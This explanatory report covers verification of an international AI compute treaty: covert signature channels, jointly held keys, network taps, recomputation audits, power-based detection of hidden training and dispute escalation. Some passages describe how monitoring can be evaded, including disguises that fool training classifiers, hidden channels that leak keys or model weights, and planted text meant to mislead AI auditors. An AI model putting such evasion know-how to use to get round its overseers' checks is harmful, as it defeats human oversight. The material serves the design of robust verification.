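In 1978 the US was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that the messages needed signatures the Soviets could verify and the Americans couldn't forge.

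According to ScienceBlogs, there would have been 100 missiles, and trucks would have moved real and dummy loads between the sites. A sealed unit at each site would have reported "missile" or "no missile", using a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. If more than 100 sites had reported a missile, the Americans would have been in breach. (The blog links the plan to the SALT II arms treaty, but one of its readers doubts that the treaty limited Minuteman missiles in this way.)

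Simmons realised that the Soviet module could hide extra information in its replies. Ten hidden bits could identify any of the 1,000 silos, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so the Soviets could have learned where to aim. The National Security Agency accepted the theory but thought the leak would be easy to prevent in practice. The US eventually dropped the plan because of its cost.

Simmons named this hidden path a subliminal channel. It exists because many signature schemes allow more than one valid signature for the same message. If there are two, the device can choose one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The host finds the signature valid and sees nothing wrong.

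Most such schemes offer far more than two choices. In one that Simmons analysed, the signer picks a fresh random number $r$ for each message $m$, computes a public value $x$ from it, and finds the $y$ that satisfies

$$m = ux + ry \pmod{p-1},$$

where $u$ is the private key and $p$ a public prime number. The signature consists of $x$ and $y$. Anyone who knows $u$ can solve the equation for $r$, so a dishonest device can put a hidden message in place of the random number. The hidden message can be as long as the open one. Its recipient must know the private key, but a verifier that supplied the device might well have kept a copy.

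If a monitoring device in a data centre signed one report an hour, using a new 256-bit random number each time, it could leak up to 280 kilobytes a year. That is much too little to hold an AI model, but a single signature could carry the encryption key that protects the model.

### Signatures with no room for a message

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed letting the host take part in each signature. He called the host an "active warden", after the prison guard in Simmons's original illustration, who reads the letters that two prisoners exchange. In outline:

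1. The device picks a random number and sends the host a commitment to it.
2. The host picks a second random number and sends it to the device.
3. The device multiplies the two, signs using the product, and reveals its own number so that the host can check it against the commitment.
4. The host checks the signature, makes a further random change that leaves it valid, and forwards it.

Neither side controls the final random number, so the device can't hide a message in it. The device can still convey one bit by stopping before it finishes, but the host sees this. The device can also hide a little information in its public key, though only once. Timing and electrical signals need separate protection, such as the relay in the two-processor design.

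Desmedt only sketched the security proofs and considered the signature scheme less practical than a simpler version for authentication alone. In that version, the receiver asks the sender random questions, and the host disguises both the questions and the answers. But this convinces only the receiver, at that moment, so it leaves no evidence to show a third party.

Two other defences suit an AI treaty. The parties can choose a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, or they can have the prover's and verifier's modules sign together, each adding a random number it committed to beforehand. With joint signing, the prover should combine the two partial signatures itself and forward only the result, because the verifier's partial signature could itself carry a hidden message.

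### The keys at stake

Each chip's attestation key should never leave the chip, but the verification system also depends on keys that people or organisations hold.

| Key | Usual holder | What misuse allows | What happens if it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate key | Chip vendor | Valid identities for chips that don't exist | New chips can't enrol until there is a new key |
| Firmware-signing key | Chip vendor | Low-level software that misreports what a chip runs | Chips get no more security updates |
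| Licence key | Authorising body | Unlimited use of chips that need licences | All those chips eventually stop |
| Monitoring-device key | Supplier of the device | False reports about the prover's traffic | One device goes silent until someone replaces it |

The last key concerns only one device. Misuse of any of the other three could affect every chip from a vendor, so those three most need joint custody.

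### A key that nobody ever holds

In Myst, the signing device made from untrusted smartcard chips, all three chips in a group had to sign, and none ever held the whole key. A threshold signature is more flexible, because key holders can make it whenever a set number of them take part. For a two-of-three rule, the parties can create the key as follows:

1. Each party $i$ picks two random numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, which define a line $f_i(z) = a_i + b_i z$.
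2. It privately sends each party $j$ the value $f_i(j)$. It also publishes scrambled versions of $a_i$ and $b_i$, which let the others check that value without revealing the numbers.
3. Each party adds up the values it has received and its own. The total, $s_j$, is its share of the key, and is a point on the sum of the three lines, $F(z)$.
4. The private key is $x = F(0) = a_1 + a_2 + a_3$. Nobody calculates it, but anyone can work out the matching public key from the published values.

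As in Myst, the parties exchange commitments before they publish.

Suppose the three lines are $5 + 2z$, $1 + 4z$ and $3 + z$. Their sum is $9 + 7z$, so the shares are 16, 23 and 30 and the private key is 9. Two points determine a line, so the first two parties could recover the key as $2 \times 16 - 23 = 9$. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because one point fits any number of lines and real shares, which are about 256 bits long, wrap around at a fixed prime.

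The parties don't recover the key to sign. Each applies the same weights to its own share, and the partial signatures add up to

$$\sigma = (r_1 - 2s_1e) + (r_2 + s_2e) = r - xe,$$

where $r$ and $e$ are the summed random numbers and the message hash, as in Myst. To require more signers, the parties use curves instead of lines. A chip receives one ordinary signature and checks it against one public key, so it needs no extra hardware if it already supports that type of signature.

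The drawback is that the signature doesn't show who took part. If the treaty needs to hold approvers responsible, chips could store a separate public key for each party and count the signatures.

### Three rules for two rivals

Suppose A and B are rivals and A, which already has its own share, wants to forge a signature. The table assumes that A has a 10% chance of stealing each of the other shares, that each holder has a 1% chance a year of permanently losing its share, and that all these events are independent.

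| Rule | Who can sign | Who can block | Chance that A can forge | Yearly chance of losing the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two | A and B together | A or B alone | 10% | 2% |
| Two of three, with a neutral party | Any two | Any two | 19% | 0.03% |
| Three of five, with three other parties | Any three | Any three | 5% | 0.001% |

Under a two-of-two scheme, rivals A and B must both sign, so either can block a signature by refusing. Adding a neutral party and requiring any two of the three shares lets signing continue when one rival refuses, but it also makes forgery easier, because A can now steal either B's share or the neutral party's. A could also persuade the neutral party to sign, and B could not stop them. Both rivals would therefore have strong reasons to infiltrate or pressure the neutral party.

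A three-of-five threshold protects better against both theft and loss. But of the ten possible groups of three, seven leave out at least one of the rivals, A and B, and one of those seven leaves out both. The three other parties could therefore approve software for A's and B's chips against the wishes of both.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. If an update needs $k$ of $n$ votes, blocking it takes $n - k + 1$ votes, as with roots of trust. Aarne and Petrie give $n - k$, which is one too few, because in a three-of-five system a state with two votes could still lose to the other three. They suggest that small states share a single veto as a bloc. A drawback of requiring unanimity is that the member most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are.

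The right signing rule depends on the key. A two-of-two rule, under which both sides must sign, suits certificates and monitoring reports, where forgery is the main danger. If one side refuses to certify new chips, the chips already enrolled keep running, and if a report lacks a signature, inspectors can investigate. Refusing to sign firmware or licences can do much more damage.

### Switching off a rival's chips

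If chips need licences and every licence needs both rivals' signatures, either side can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Few states would accept this for chips that their economy or armed forces depend on.

Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence signed by any one of several major states, so that a chip stops only if all of them refuse. But a state in that group could then license its own forbidden training run. They also consider letting chips always perform a minimum level of computing, even without current approval. This would protect small users but would be very hard to build into early versions.

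*Verifying International Agreements on AI* contains a more promising idea for a treaty that relies on detection. The prover grants its own licences, but only through a few designated chips whose communications the verifier monitors. The verifier can't refuse a licence, but it learns of every one, including any for chips missing from the registry. Because a saboteur could stop the prover's data centres by destroying the licensing chips, the prover would keep spares in secure places.

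### Vendors under government pressure

Joint custody of the certificate key would stop a government from ordering its vendor to certify chips that don't exist, since the vendor's signature would no longer be enough. For this to work, the treaty has to count shares by government rather than by organisation. If an American vendor, an American agency and a Chinese agency held one share each under a two-of-three rule, the US could sign alone.

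A vendor could also design the chip to accept a second, secret key. No arrangement for holding the official key would prevent that, so joint custody doesn't replace inspection of the design and the finished chips.

### Urgent patches and secret extensions

Security updates need quick approval, but a state that can exploit a flaw has an incentive to delay the fix. In Aarne and Petrie's proposed basic scheme, all the approving states must sign each new version of the firmware. Each version expires after, say, three months, or one month early on, when bugs are most likely, and a chip with expired firmware locks itself.

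Making each version expire forces owners to update, but it also lets any approver threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. The threat is most dangerous when it comes from a state that has secretly freed its own chips from expiry. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority postpone the current version's expiry.

A group of states could use extensions to cheat by approving a stricter version in public, secretly extending the old one, and continuing to use it in some of their data centres. Chips could report which version they run, but a state could hide some in a secret hall and claim they had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a processor that numbers every signature and will not sign conflicting versions, but nobody has yet worked out the details.

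For verification alone, the verifier can respond to a newly discovered flaw by immediately rejecting reports from the flawed version, which requires no joint signature. New code that every chip must run should get a slower review, because a back door is easier to hide in a hurried patch.

### Lost shares and departing members

Petrie recommends storing keys in certified hardware security modules, in rooms with strictly controlled access. With threshold signatures, the parties can also replace the shares without changing the key. Each party picks a random line that equals zero at $z = 0$ and distributes its values as before. If these lines add up to $5z$, the shares in the example change from 16, 23 and 30 to 21, 33 and 45. The key is still 9, since $2 \times 21 - 33 = 9$, but an old share no longer works with a new one.

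If the parties replace their shares regularly, a thief has to steal enough of them before the next change. Replacement also lets the parties restore a lost share or exclude a member that leaves. If any two of three shares are enough to sign, the remaining two states can issue themselves new shares, and a thief who steals one of these cannot combine it with the departed state's old share. But no party can prove that it has deleted its old share, and any two that kept theirs could still sign. If there are only two shares and signing requires both, the remaining state cannot sign alone, so chips would need a second public key ready in case the other state leaves.

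Withdrawal also raises the question of what happens to the departing state's chips. If the chips enforce jointly signed rules, they stay bound until their firmware expires and then lock. If the chips only report, the state can use them freely at once. Aarne and Petrie compare the two arrangements with a simple model of an AI race. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. No state gains by breaking the agreement first as long as

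$$W(1 - d)w < 1,$$

where $W$ is the value of winning the race, $d$ the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and $w$ the chance that the first to break the agreement wins. If $W = 1.5$ and $d = 10\%$, the agreement holds as long as $w$ is below 74%.

If an agreement provides only for verification, a state can drop its own limits as soon as it detects a breach by its rival, which keeps $w$ close to 50%. If the limits are enforced on the chips, a state that has secretly compromised its own chips can pull ahead while its rival's remain locked, so $w$ may be much higher. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, provided it addresses the risks that led to the treaty. They acknowledge that states would probably rather lose the race than suffer a catastrophe, so the model may make breaking the agreement look less tempting than it is.

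### Chips made before joint custody

Today's vendors created their certificate and firmware keys alone. Splitting such a key into shares now would achieve little, because the vendor, or its government, might keep a complete copy. The parties have to generate a new key together and get existing chips to reject the old one.

Not all chips can do this. Some start-up code is stored in permanent memory, where no update can change it. In Petrie's off-switch, the authorising body's public key is part of the circuit, which prevents tampering but also prevents replacement. For chips like these, joint custody has to begin before manufacture.

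For older chips, in-person enrolment already guards against false vendor certificates, and both sides can sign each entry in the registry. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on makers' records, and hope that owners would return some chips for refitting. But a registry doesn't help with firmware, because a chip that accepts the vendor's old firmware key will run whatever the key's holder signs. Such a chip's reports deserve less trust for as long as it stays in use.

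### Who should approve firmware

Secure boot lets a chip run only low-level software that has been approved, normally by the vendor. This software can control everything the chip does, including what it reports, so a prover able to approve its own version could make the chip report a forbidden training run as permitted work without opening the server. If the verifier doesn't trust the vendor, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that it may be possible to revoke the vendor's key and let the verifier approve the software instead.

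The objection to giving the verifier sole power of approval is that the verifier may be a rival state or act for one. It could approve software that spied on the prover or shut down its chips, though it would still need a way to install that software. It could also refuse to approve repairs that the prover needed to protect itself from hackers. A government that wouldn't let a rival choose the software on its military computers is unlikely to give one this power over its AI chips.

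Requiring both signatures removes the danger of hostile software, since the prover can reject anything it dislikes, but it lets the verifier block repairs. The treaty can reduce this second danger by requiring joint approval only for the small layer of software that measures everything else and signs the reports. The prover could then change the rest freely, and the verifier would see the new measurement and decide whether to accept it. The small layer would rarely change, and both sides could examine it thoroughly. Its approval shouldn't expire automatically, so that if the two sides disagreed about an update, the chip would keep working on the old version, though its reports might be doubtful.

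## Checking attestation against independent signals

Joint custody stops either side from signing alone, but a prover that has broken an enclave can still get false data into a properly signed report. To catch this, the verifier needs evidence from outside the enclave. A chip that runs a forbidden workload still draws power, fills its memory and exchanges data with other machines, and the verifier can compare each of these with the work the attestation describes.

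### One request through a network tap

A network tap copies the traffic on a data link. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, divides a data centre into pods of up to a few hundred chips. The chips in a pod exchange data over fast internal links, but all other data enters and leaves through an external link with a tap on it. The taps use splitters and a processor for each side, so the verifier receives only hashes. With 250 chips per pod, the example centre would have 40 pods to monitor.

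Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in one of these pods:

1. The question and the answer cross the tapped link, mixed with file transfers and other customers' traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in fixed groups of packets, without knowing what they contain, and sends the hashes out as commitments. The two sides record when each hash arrives, because a timestamp from the tap could hide a message.
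3. The prover keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to recreate it exactly. It also writes a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each piece of work.
4. Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The prover loads the matching traffic into a closed audit environment in its own building, together with the model and its settings. This could be as small as three racks of computers.
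6. Separate computers belonging to the prover, the verifier and a third party check the traffic against the hashes, reassemble the question and run the model again.
7. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

The prover commits to its records in step 2, before it knows which of them the verifier will pick. If it can't produce traffic that matches a chosen hash, it fails the audit outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the cause may be a false record or a technical fault, and the treaty needs a procedure for telling the two apart.

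A forged attestation might state that a pod runs only an approved model. If the prover has used a forbidden model to answer customers, the approved one won't reproduce the sampled answers. The tap also helps with the gap Gloria Z identified, in which an operator starts a second virtual machine without reporting it. Anything that machine sends out of the pod crosses the same tap, so the prover has to account for it.

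Some treaty rules take judgement to check because they concern what people use a model for. Cankaya suggests that AI systems inside the audit environment could read the samples, though a prover might plant text in its records to mislead them. The verifier can also recheck old commitments with better software, so a cheater risks being caught later by methods that don't exist yet.

### Repeating a computation exactly

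Cankaya argues that to make the rounding repeatable, the prover should avoid calculations whose order depends on chance timing and record five things: the type of chip, the exact model, how the chips divided the work, the software versions, and how many requests the chip processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. With these records, an ordinary processor can imitate the original chip's rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training), using a program he had not yet optimized for speed.

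Exact repetition also makes it harder to smuggle data out. If the verifier accepted answers that differed slightly from its own, the prover could hide information in the differences. Statistical tests can limit how much information gets through but can't reduce it to zero.

Training is harder to check this way because a large run spreads across many pods. Either the monitored area has to contain the whole cluster, or taps have to cover the internal links, which carry far more data. Cankaya expects the verifier could realistically capture only random samples of that traffic.

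Some activity, such as a technician's remote session or a job whose settings nobody logged, may never be exactly repeatable. If such work accounted for 2% of the example centre's computing, it could hide the equivalent of 200 chips. A treaty would therefore have to cap the share of work that the prover can't repeat, and require the prover to store all the traffic from that work.

### What zero-knowledge audits would cost

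A zero-knowledge proof could replace the audit environment. It would let the prover show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model, so no verifier equipment would handle the prover's data during the audit.

Cankaya bases his cost estimate on zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that speed, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. The table applies this rate to a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. The last two columns give the smallest non-compliant share of requests that could be ruled out with 95% confidence if no proof failed that day.

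| Chips producing proofs | Share of the fleet | Proofs a day (13 billion parameters) | Rules out shares above | Same, for a model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,080 | 0.28% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 10,800 | 0.028% | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | 0.0028% | 0.028% |

With 100 proving chips, the prover would prove only one request in 1.6 million. The last column assumes that the compute needed for a proof grows with the square root of the model's size, a trend measured on much smaller models.

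If every request takes the same amount of computing, 0.028% of the fleet's work is the output of 56 chips. The example centre could devote the same share of its chips, five, to proofs. They would produce about 540 proofs a day and rule out cheating on more than 0.56% of the centre's work, which is also the output of 56 chips. After a week of clean audits, that figure would fall to eight chips if any cheating continued at a steady rate.

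These figures depend above all on the records being complete. If 100 chips trained a forbidden model and left no records, the prover could prove every recorded request and the audit would still find nothing. The verifier must also choose its samples at random after receiving the commitments.

The proofs themselves also have limits. The 803-second figure is for answering a request, not for training. A proof shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the treaty allows the use. Systems like zkLLM also require the model's structure to be public, and a company may want to keep it secret. They calculate with whole numbers, so their results differ slightly from those of an AI chip. Imitating the chip's rounding inside a proof is still unsolved, so Cankaya prefers the audit environment for now.

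### Timed memory challenges

The verifier can also test what a machine holds in its memory. A device near the server requests the data at an unpredictable position and times the reply. According to Cankaya, a server reads its own main memory in about 0.1 microseconds. Fetching the data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, and even a very fast disk takes about 3. A late reply suggests that the data isn't where the prover claims.

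Memory checks can confirm that a server has loaded the declared model. The verifier can also fill the whole memory with random data and then check random positions, which leaves no room for a hidden model. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours.

In 30 days, a pod of 250 chips can perform at most about $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. If the verifier wiped every pod once a month and no progress survived, no single pod could reach the $10^{24}$-FLOP limit.

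A cheater might keep a copy of its work on another machine or in storage that the wipe doesn't reach. To rule out a copy on another machine, the verifier has to disconnect the pod or measure delays precisely enough to detect outside help. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's main memory from another's, so disconnecting the pod before wiping it is safer for now.

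### Recognising training by its power use

Classifiers are programs that use readings such as power use to infer whether a chip is training a model. Ansari reports that they had reached 95% accuracy in identifying training across ten kinds of model, but in clouds where nobody was trying to hide anything. As of April 2026, nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion, though three papers have since done so.

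In June, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine performance counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. For five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternated between inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier that detects it. In September, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. A month later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply to a whole facility. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, and the meter can track the resulting rise and fall in power use.

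| | Chip counters | Probe on one chip | Facility meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 2 or more |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Disguises new to the detector | 95.2% accuracy on average; 43–87% when the evader had studied the classifier | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule | Best of eight disguises: at least 87% of runs detected within a day |
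| Cost of the disguise | Not measured in the same way | 28–69% of training speed | 93–267% more computation for the same result, in small tests |
| Tested on | Nine chip models, up to eight chips together | One chip | Simulated data |

These results are much better evidence than the old 95% figure, and they suggest that disguising a training run substantially slows it or weakens the resulting model. A 28–69% loss of speed would lengthen the 116-day run on 100 chips to between 161 and 377 days. The best disguise against the facility meter doesn't slow the chips, so the run would still reach the limit in 116 days. But if the small tests are a good guide, the resulting model would be only as good as one trained openly with 27–52% of the computation.

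The counters are the least independent of the three, because a prover that controls the chip's software could fabricate the readings. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if secure hardware prevents this, so the counters would be unreliable if the enclaves and firmware were compromised. A verifier could still compare the chip's own power reading with an outside meter's, as Rahman and Tajdari did for 49 workloads on a desktop computer.

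False alarms are also a problem. The counter-based classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training, so in any half-minute about 300 of the example centre's 10,000 chips would raise a false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues combine a whole day's readings and accept a false alarm on one day in a thousand. With a meter on each of the 40 pods, that would still mean about 15 false alarms a year.

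A more serious limitation of the facility meter is that it could miss a small forbidden run. In the simulation, the suspicious run accounts for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, while the ordinary background includes four training runs of 1.25% each, which the detector is meant to ignore. A forbidden run on 100 of 10,000 chips would look much like one of these. To detect it, the verifier would have to meter individual pods or racks, which is closer to the conditions of the single-chip test. The verifier would also have to check for batteries and other equipment that smooth out the power draw before it reaches the meter.

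### Heat and cooling

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat, so the cooling system offers a second estimate of total power. If water carries the heat away, that power is

$$P = \dot{m}\,c\,\Delta T,$$

where $\dot{m}$ is the mass of water that flows past each second, $c$ the heat needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree, and $\Delta T$ the rise in temperature. Water and metal warm up slowly, which blurs the one-second rhythm of training. Cooling data can therefore show how busy a hall is, but not what it is doing.

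At 1,200 watts each, the example centre's chips would give off 12 megawatts of heat. A measurement error of 1% is 120 kilowatts, the heat from 100 chips. The measurement is accurate enough to expose an undeclared power cable that feeds thousands of chips, but the heat from a small forbidden run would be smaller than the error. A prover could also hide a run by declaring other work that uses the same amount of energy.

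### Satellite images and reports by staff

Satellites can look for undeclared data halls. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal a data centre by its heat, but a hall with 100 chips would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary commercial building. Training BLOOM, a large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. A cheater could put a few racks in a factory that already gives off more heat than that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images only as a less robust supplement to other evidence.

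People may notice things that sensors miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews will be effective, because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, however, describes their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

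Staff reports are better at exposing large violations than small ones, because larger violations need more accomplices. If each accomplice has an independent 1% chance of reporting the violation, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten accomplices and 87% with 200. The true chances may be lower, because a government would choose people it trusted and could punish their families.

### The six layers

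*Verifying International Agreements on AI* organises most of these signals into six layers and argues that each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. The last column of the table covers the case where every enclave fails.

| Layer | What it depends on | If every enclave failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | The chips' keys and firmware | Fails |
| 2. Network taps | The taps, and secure computers to analyse their records | Survives if those computers don't rely on enclaves |
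| 3. Power meters and similar sensors | The sensors, and secure computers to repeat declared work | Survives on the same condition |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff who are willing to report | Survives |
| 5. Interviews with staff | Accomplices who can't lie convincingly | Survives |
| 6. National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Survives |

The second and third layers both need somewhere safe to process the prover's secrets. Using commercial enclaves for this might save money, but one attack could then defeat three layers at once. Cankaya avoids this by giving each side its own computers under guard. But the taps, meters and audit computers are all in the prover's building, so a failure of physical security could still defeat both the second and third layers.

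A government can weaken two of the last three layers, whistleblowing and interviews, by frightening its staff into silence. Intelligence agencies can still collect evidence, but other states may find that evidence hard to check.

The scheme is also designed to detect thousands of chips running for several months, so a 100-chip run falls below its intended scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that states could circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation.

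### Keeping one false story consistent

Here, two signals are independent if compromising one gives the prover no control over the other. A prover that cheats must then give a false account that is consistent with every signal.

Suppose the prover uses 100 chips to train a forbidden model and forges attestations claiming that they answered customers' questions. The prover escapes detection only if the tapped traffic contains answers that the audit computers can reproduce, the pod's power use looks like that of chips answering questions, a memory challenge finds the declared model, and everyone involved keeps quiet.

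The answers cause the prover the most trouble, because some chip has to compute them. If the prover computes them on secret chips elsewhere, it could more easily have trained the forbidden model on those chips. It would do better to claim that the 100 chips were idle, or that its software is slower than it really is. A power meter can expose the first claim, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones.

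To test the second, the verifier can use what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. The prover keeps a register of all its work, the verifier repeats some of that work, and the prover must then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This requires a good estimate of how fast the declared work should have run. In the example centre, a 1% error could hide the work of 100 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this estimate among the unsolved research problems.

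A cheater that evades one signal can become easier to detect through another. A disguise that hides a training run from a power probe reduces training speed by 28–69%. To finish in 116 days, the prover then needs between 139 and 326 chips instead of 100, and it has to explain the missing work of all of them.

If three independent signals each have a 20% chance of exposing the run, the chance that at least one does is 49%. But if one bribed guard can falsify all three, together they provide no more assurance than a single signal.

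### Channels that bypass the tap

The tap is useful only if data can't leave the pod by another route. Cankaya considers radio signals and power lines the most capable hidden channels. He proposes using enclosures, filters and deliberate interference to reduce them to less than a kilobit per second, which he thinks is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a 13-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter would take over six years. But that rate is enough for about 60 tokens of text a second, so a hidden model could still answer questions from outside.

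Pod size also matters, because a 100-chip run fits inside a pod of 250 and the data its chips exchange would never cross a tap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting each group's external link so that it can carry text but not the much larger volume of data that groups would exchange to train together. A group of 128 chips, the paper's example, could still reach $10^{24}$ FLOP by itself in 90 days, while a group of eight would need about four years. But groups of eight would give the example centre 1,250 links to tap, compared with 40 for pods of 250, and would be too small to run some of the largest models.

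### Chips outside the system

Undeclared chips have no tap or meter and receive no memory challenges, so the main defence is still to track chips from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours this over searching for secret data centres, because these may be hard to find and better distributed training methods will let many small sites work as one. For chips that have already disappeared from the records, the verifier must rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

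## Telling a fault from cheating, and recovering from a break

Alarms from taps, meters and inspections deter cheating only if they can lead to a finding that the prover broke the treaty. Suppose a check raises an alarm in 95% of cheating cases, but the prover can explain away four in five of these alarms by blaming a loose cable or a software bug. Its chance of being found out is then 19%, just too low to deter a prover that would lose five times as much from exposure as it would gain from cheating.

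When a party blames an equipment failure, it will often be telling the truth, because equipment in a large data centre fails frequently. A verifier that treated every failure as a violation would soon destroy the treaty.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the verifier starts with a 1% suspicion that the prover is cheating, and that its check also raises an alarm in 5% of honest cases. Among 10,000 such cases, the 100 that involve cheating produce 95 alarms and the 9,900 honest ones produce 495. After one alarm, the probability of cheating is therefore

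$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 16\%.$$

A second alarm from an independent check of the same quality raises the probability of cheating to about 78%, and a third raises it to about 99%. If the second check finds nothing, the probability falls back to 1%. But a clean second result is reassuring only if a cheater has had no time to remove the evidence between checks.

The 78% figure also depends on the two alarms having separate causes. A power dip could disrupt both a meter and a network tap, and one wrong registry entry could make several checks fail. The table shows the effect of some false alarms having a cause that always sets off the second check too.

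| Share of false alarms that also set off the second check | Probability of cheating after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None beyond coincidence | 78% |
| One in ten | 56% |
| Half | 26% |

If every false alarm came from a fault that set off both checks, a second alarm would add no evidence of cheating. The verifier should therefore choose a second check that shares no software, data or power supply with the first. For example, when a repeated computation gives the wrong answer, the pod's power record is better evidence than another run of the same audit program.

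The two sides will also start with different estimates of the chance of cheating. A government that starts at 10% will reach 68% after one alarm, while one that starts at 0.1% will reach only 2%. After three independent alarms, they will be at 99.9% and 87%. Collecting more evidence brings their estimates closer together, which arguing about the first alarm probably won't do.

### Hardware faults, software errors and attacks

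Random hardware errors are rare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites two studies of memory errors, one that found up to about 1 per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to about 30. The example centre's 10,000 chips run for a combined 87.6 million hours a year, so at those rates they would have at most about three memory errors a year, and the verifier would sample few of the affected computations. Both studies are over a decade old and cover only memory, so the true number of hardware errors may be higher.

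If the error occurred on the audit computer, repeating the computation clears the alarm. If it occurred on the prover's chip, the recorded answer stays wrong, but the answers before and after it should be right.

Software errors, by contrast, cause failures wherever the faulty program runs. If a program fails to record how many requests a chip processed together, for example, audits will fail even in pods where no one is cheating. Failures caused by cheating are more likely to cluster on particular machines. A careful cheater could install a real bug across the centre as cover, so the treaty should set a deadline for fixing known bugs. An honest prover loses little by meeting it, and any failures that continue afterwards need another explanation.

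### A budget for faults

The parties can agree in advance how many failures they will tolerate. Suppose the verifier repeats 1,000 sampled computations a month and honest work fails one time in a thousand. If the treaty requires an investigation after five failures in a month, an honest prover will face one about once every 23 years.

A prover that falsified the records of 100 chips would average 11 failures a month and have a 98% chance of triggering an investigation in the first month. With 30 chips, the monthly chance would be only 37%, but the run would take more than a year to reach the limit, and the chance of an investigation in that time would exceed 99%. This check works only for false records that enter the sample, so it doesn't cover chips that the prover reports as idle, which produce no answers to repeat.

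The parties need a trial period to set the budget, but this gives a prover that plans to cheat later a reason to make its equipment look unreliable during the trial. The verifier should therefore also measure the failure rate on identical equipment outside the prover's control.

The budget also protects the prover, because a dozen deliberate failures of the verifier's device, timed to the hour, could leak a 128-bit encryption key. Less precise reporting reduces the leak:

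| What the verifier learns about each fault | Most that 12 faults in a year can reveal |
|---|---|
| The hour | 128 bits |
| The day | 73 bits |
| Only whether a month had any faults | 12 bits |

Someone who knew 12 bits of the key would still have $2^{116}$ possibilities to try. But monthly reports could delay an alarm by about a quarter of the 116 days that a 100-chip run needs. A compromise is to hold faults until the monthly report while they stay within the budget, and to report the fault that exceeds it immediately. If that happens once a year, the timing of the immediate report can reveal at most about 13 bits.

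### From an alarm to a finding

An escalation procedure should start with steps that cost the prover little and reveal little:

1. **Repeat the check.** The verifier uses different equipment where possible. This clears many random faults within a day.
2. **Isolate the machine.** Technicians disconnect it under observation, and the prover may not restart or update it, since either could erase evidence. At the $2 per chip-hour that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes for an H100, an idle eight-chip server costs $384 a day.
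3. **Reveal more records.** The prover explains the failure and opens neighbouring records in the audit environment, while the verifier takes more samples from the same pod. If this isn't enough, more people may examine the records directly, beginning with the prover's own staff.
4. **Inspect on site.** Inspectors open the server and, if necessary, send parts to a laboratory.
5. **Refer the dispute.** A standing commission of technical experts from both sides tries to settle it before it goes to governments. Studies of arms control have found permanent commissions of this kind helpful.

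Each step needs a deadline, or a forbidden run could finish before the experts reach a conclusion. If the deadlines for the five steps were 1, 1, 7, 14 and 30 days, the procedure would take at most 53 days, less than half the time that 100 chips need for such a run. The treaty should also treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach, so that the prover can't stop an investigation by blocking one of its steps.

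In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the prover switch chips off during the investigation. This would cost about $12,000 a day for a pod of 250 chips and $480,000 a day for the whole example centre, so the treaty could allow the verifier to demand it much sooner for a pod than for the centre.

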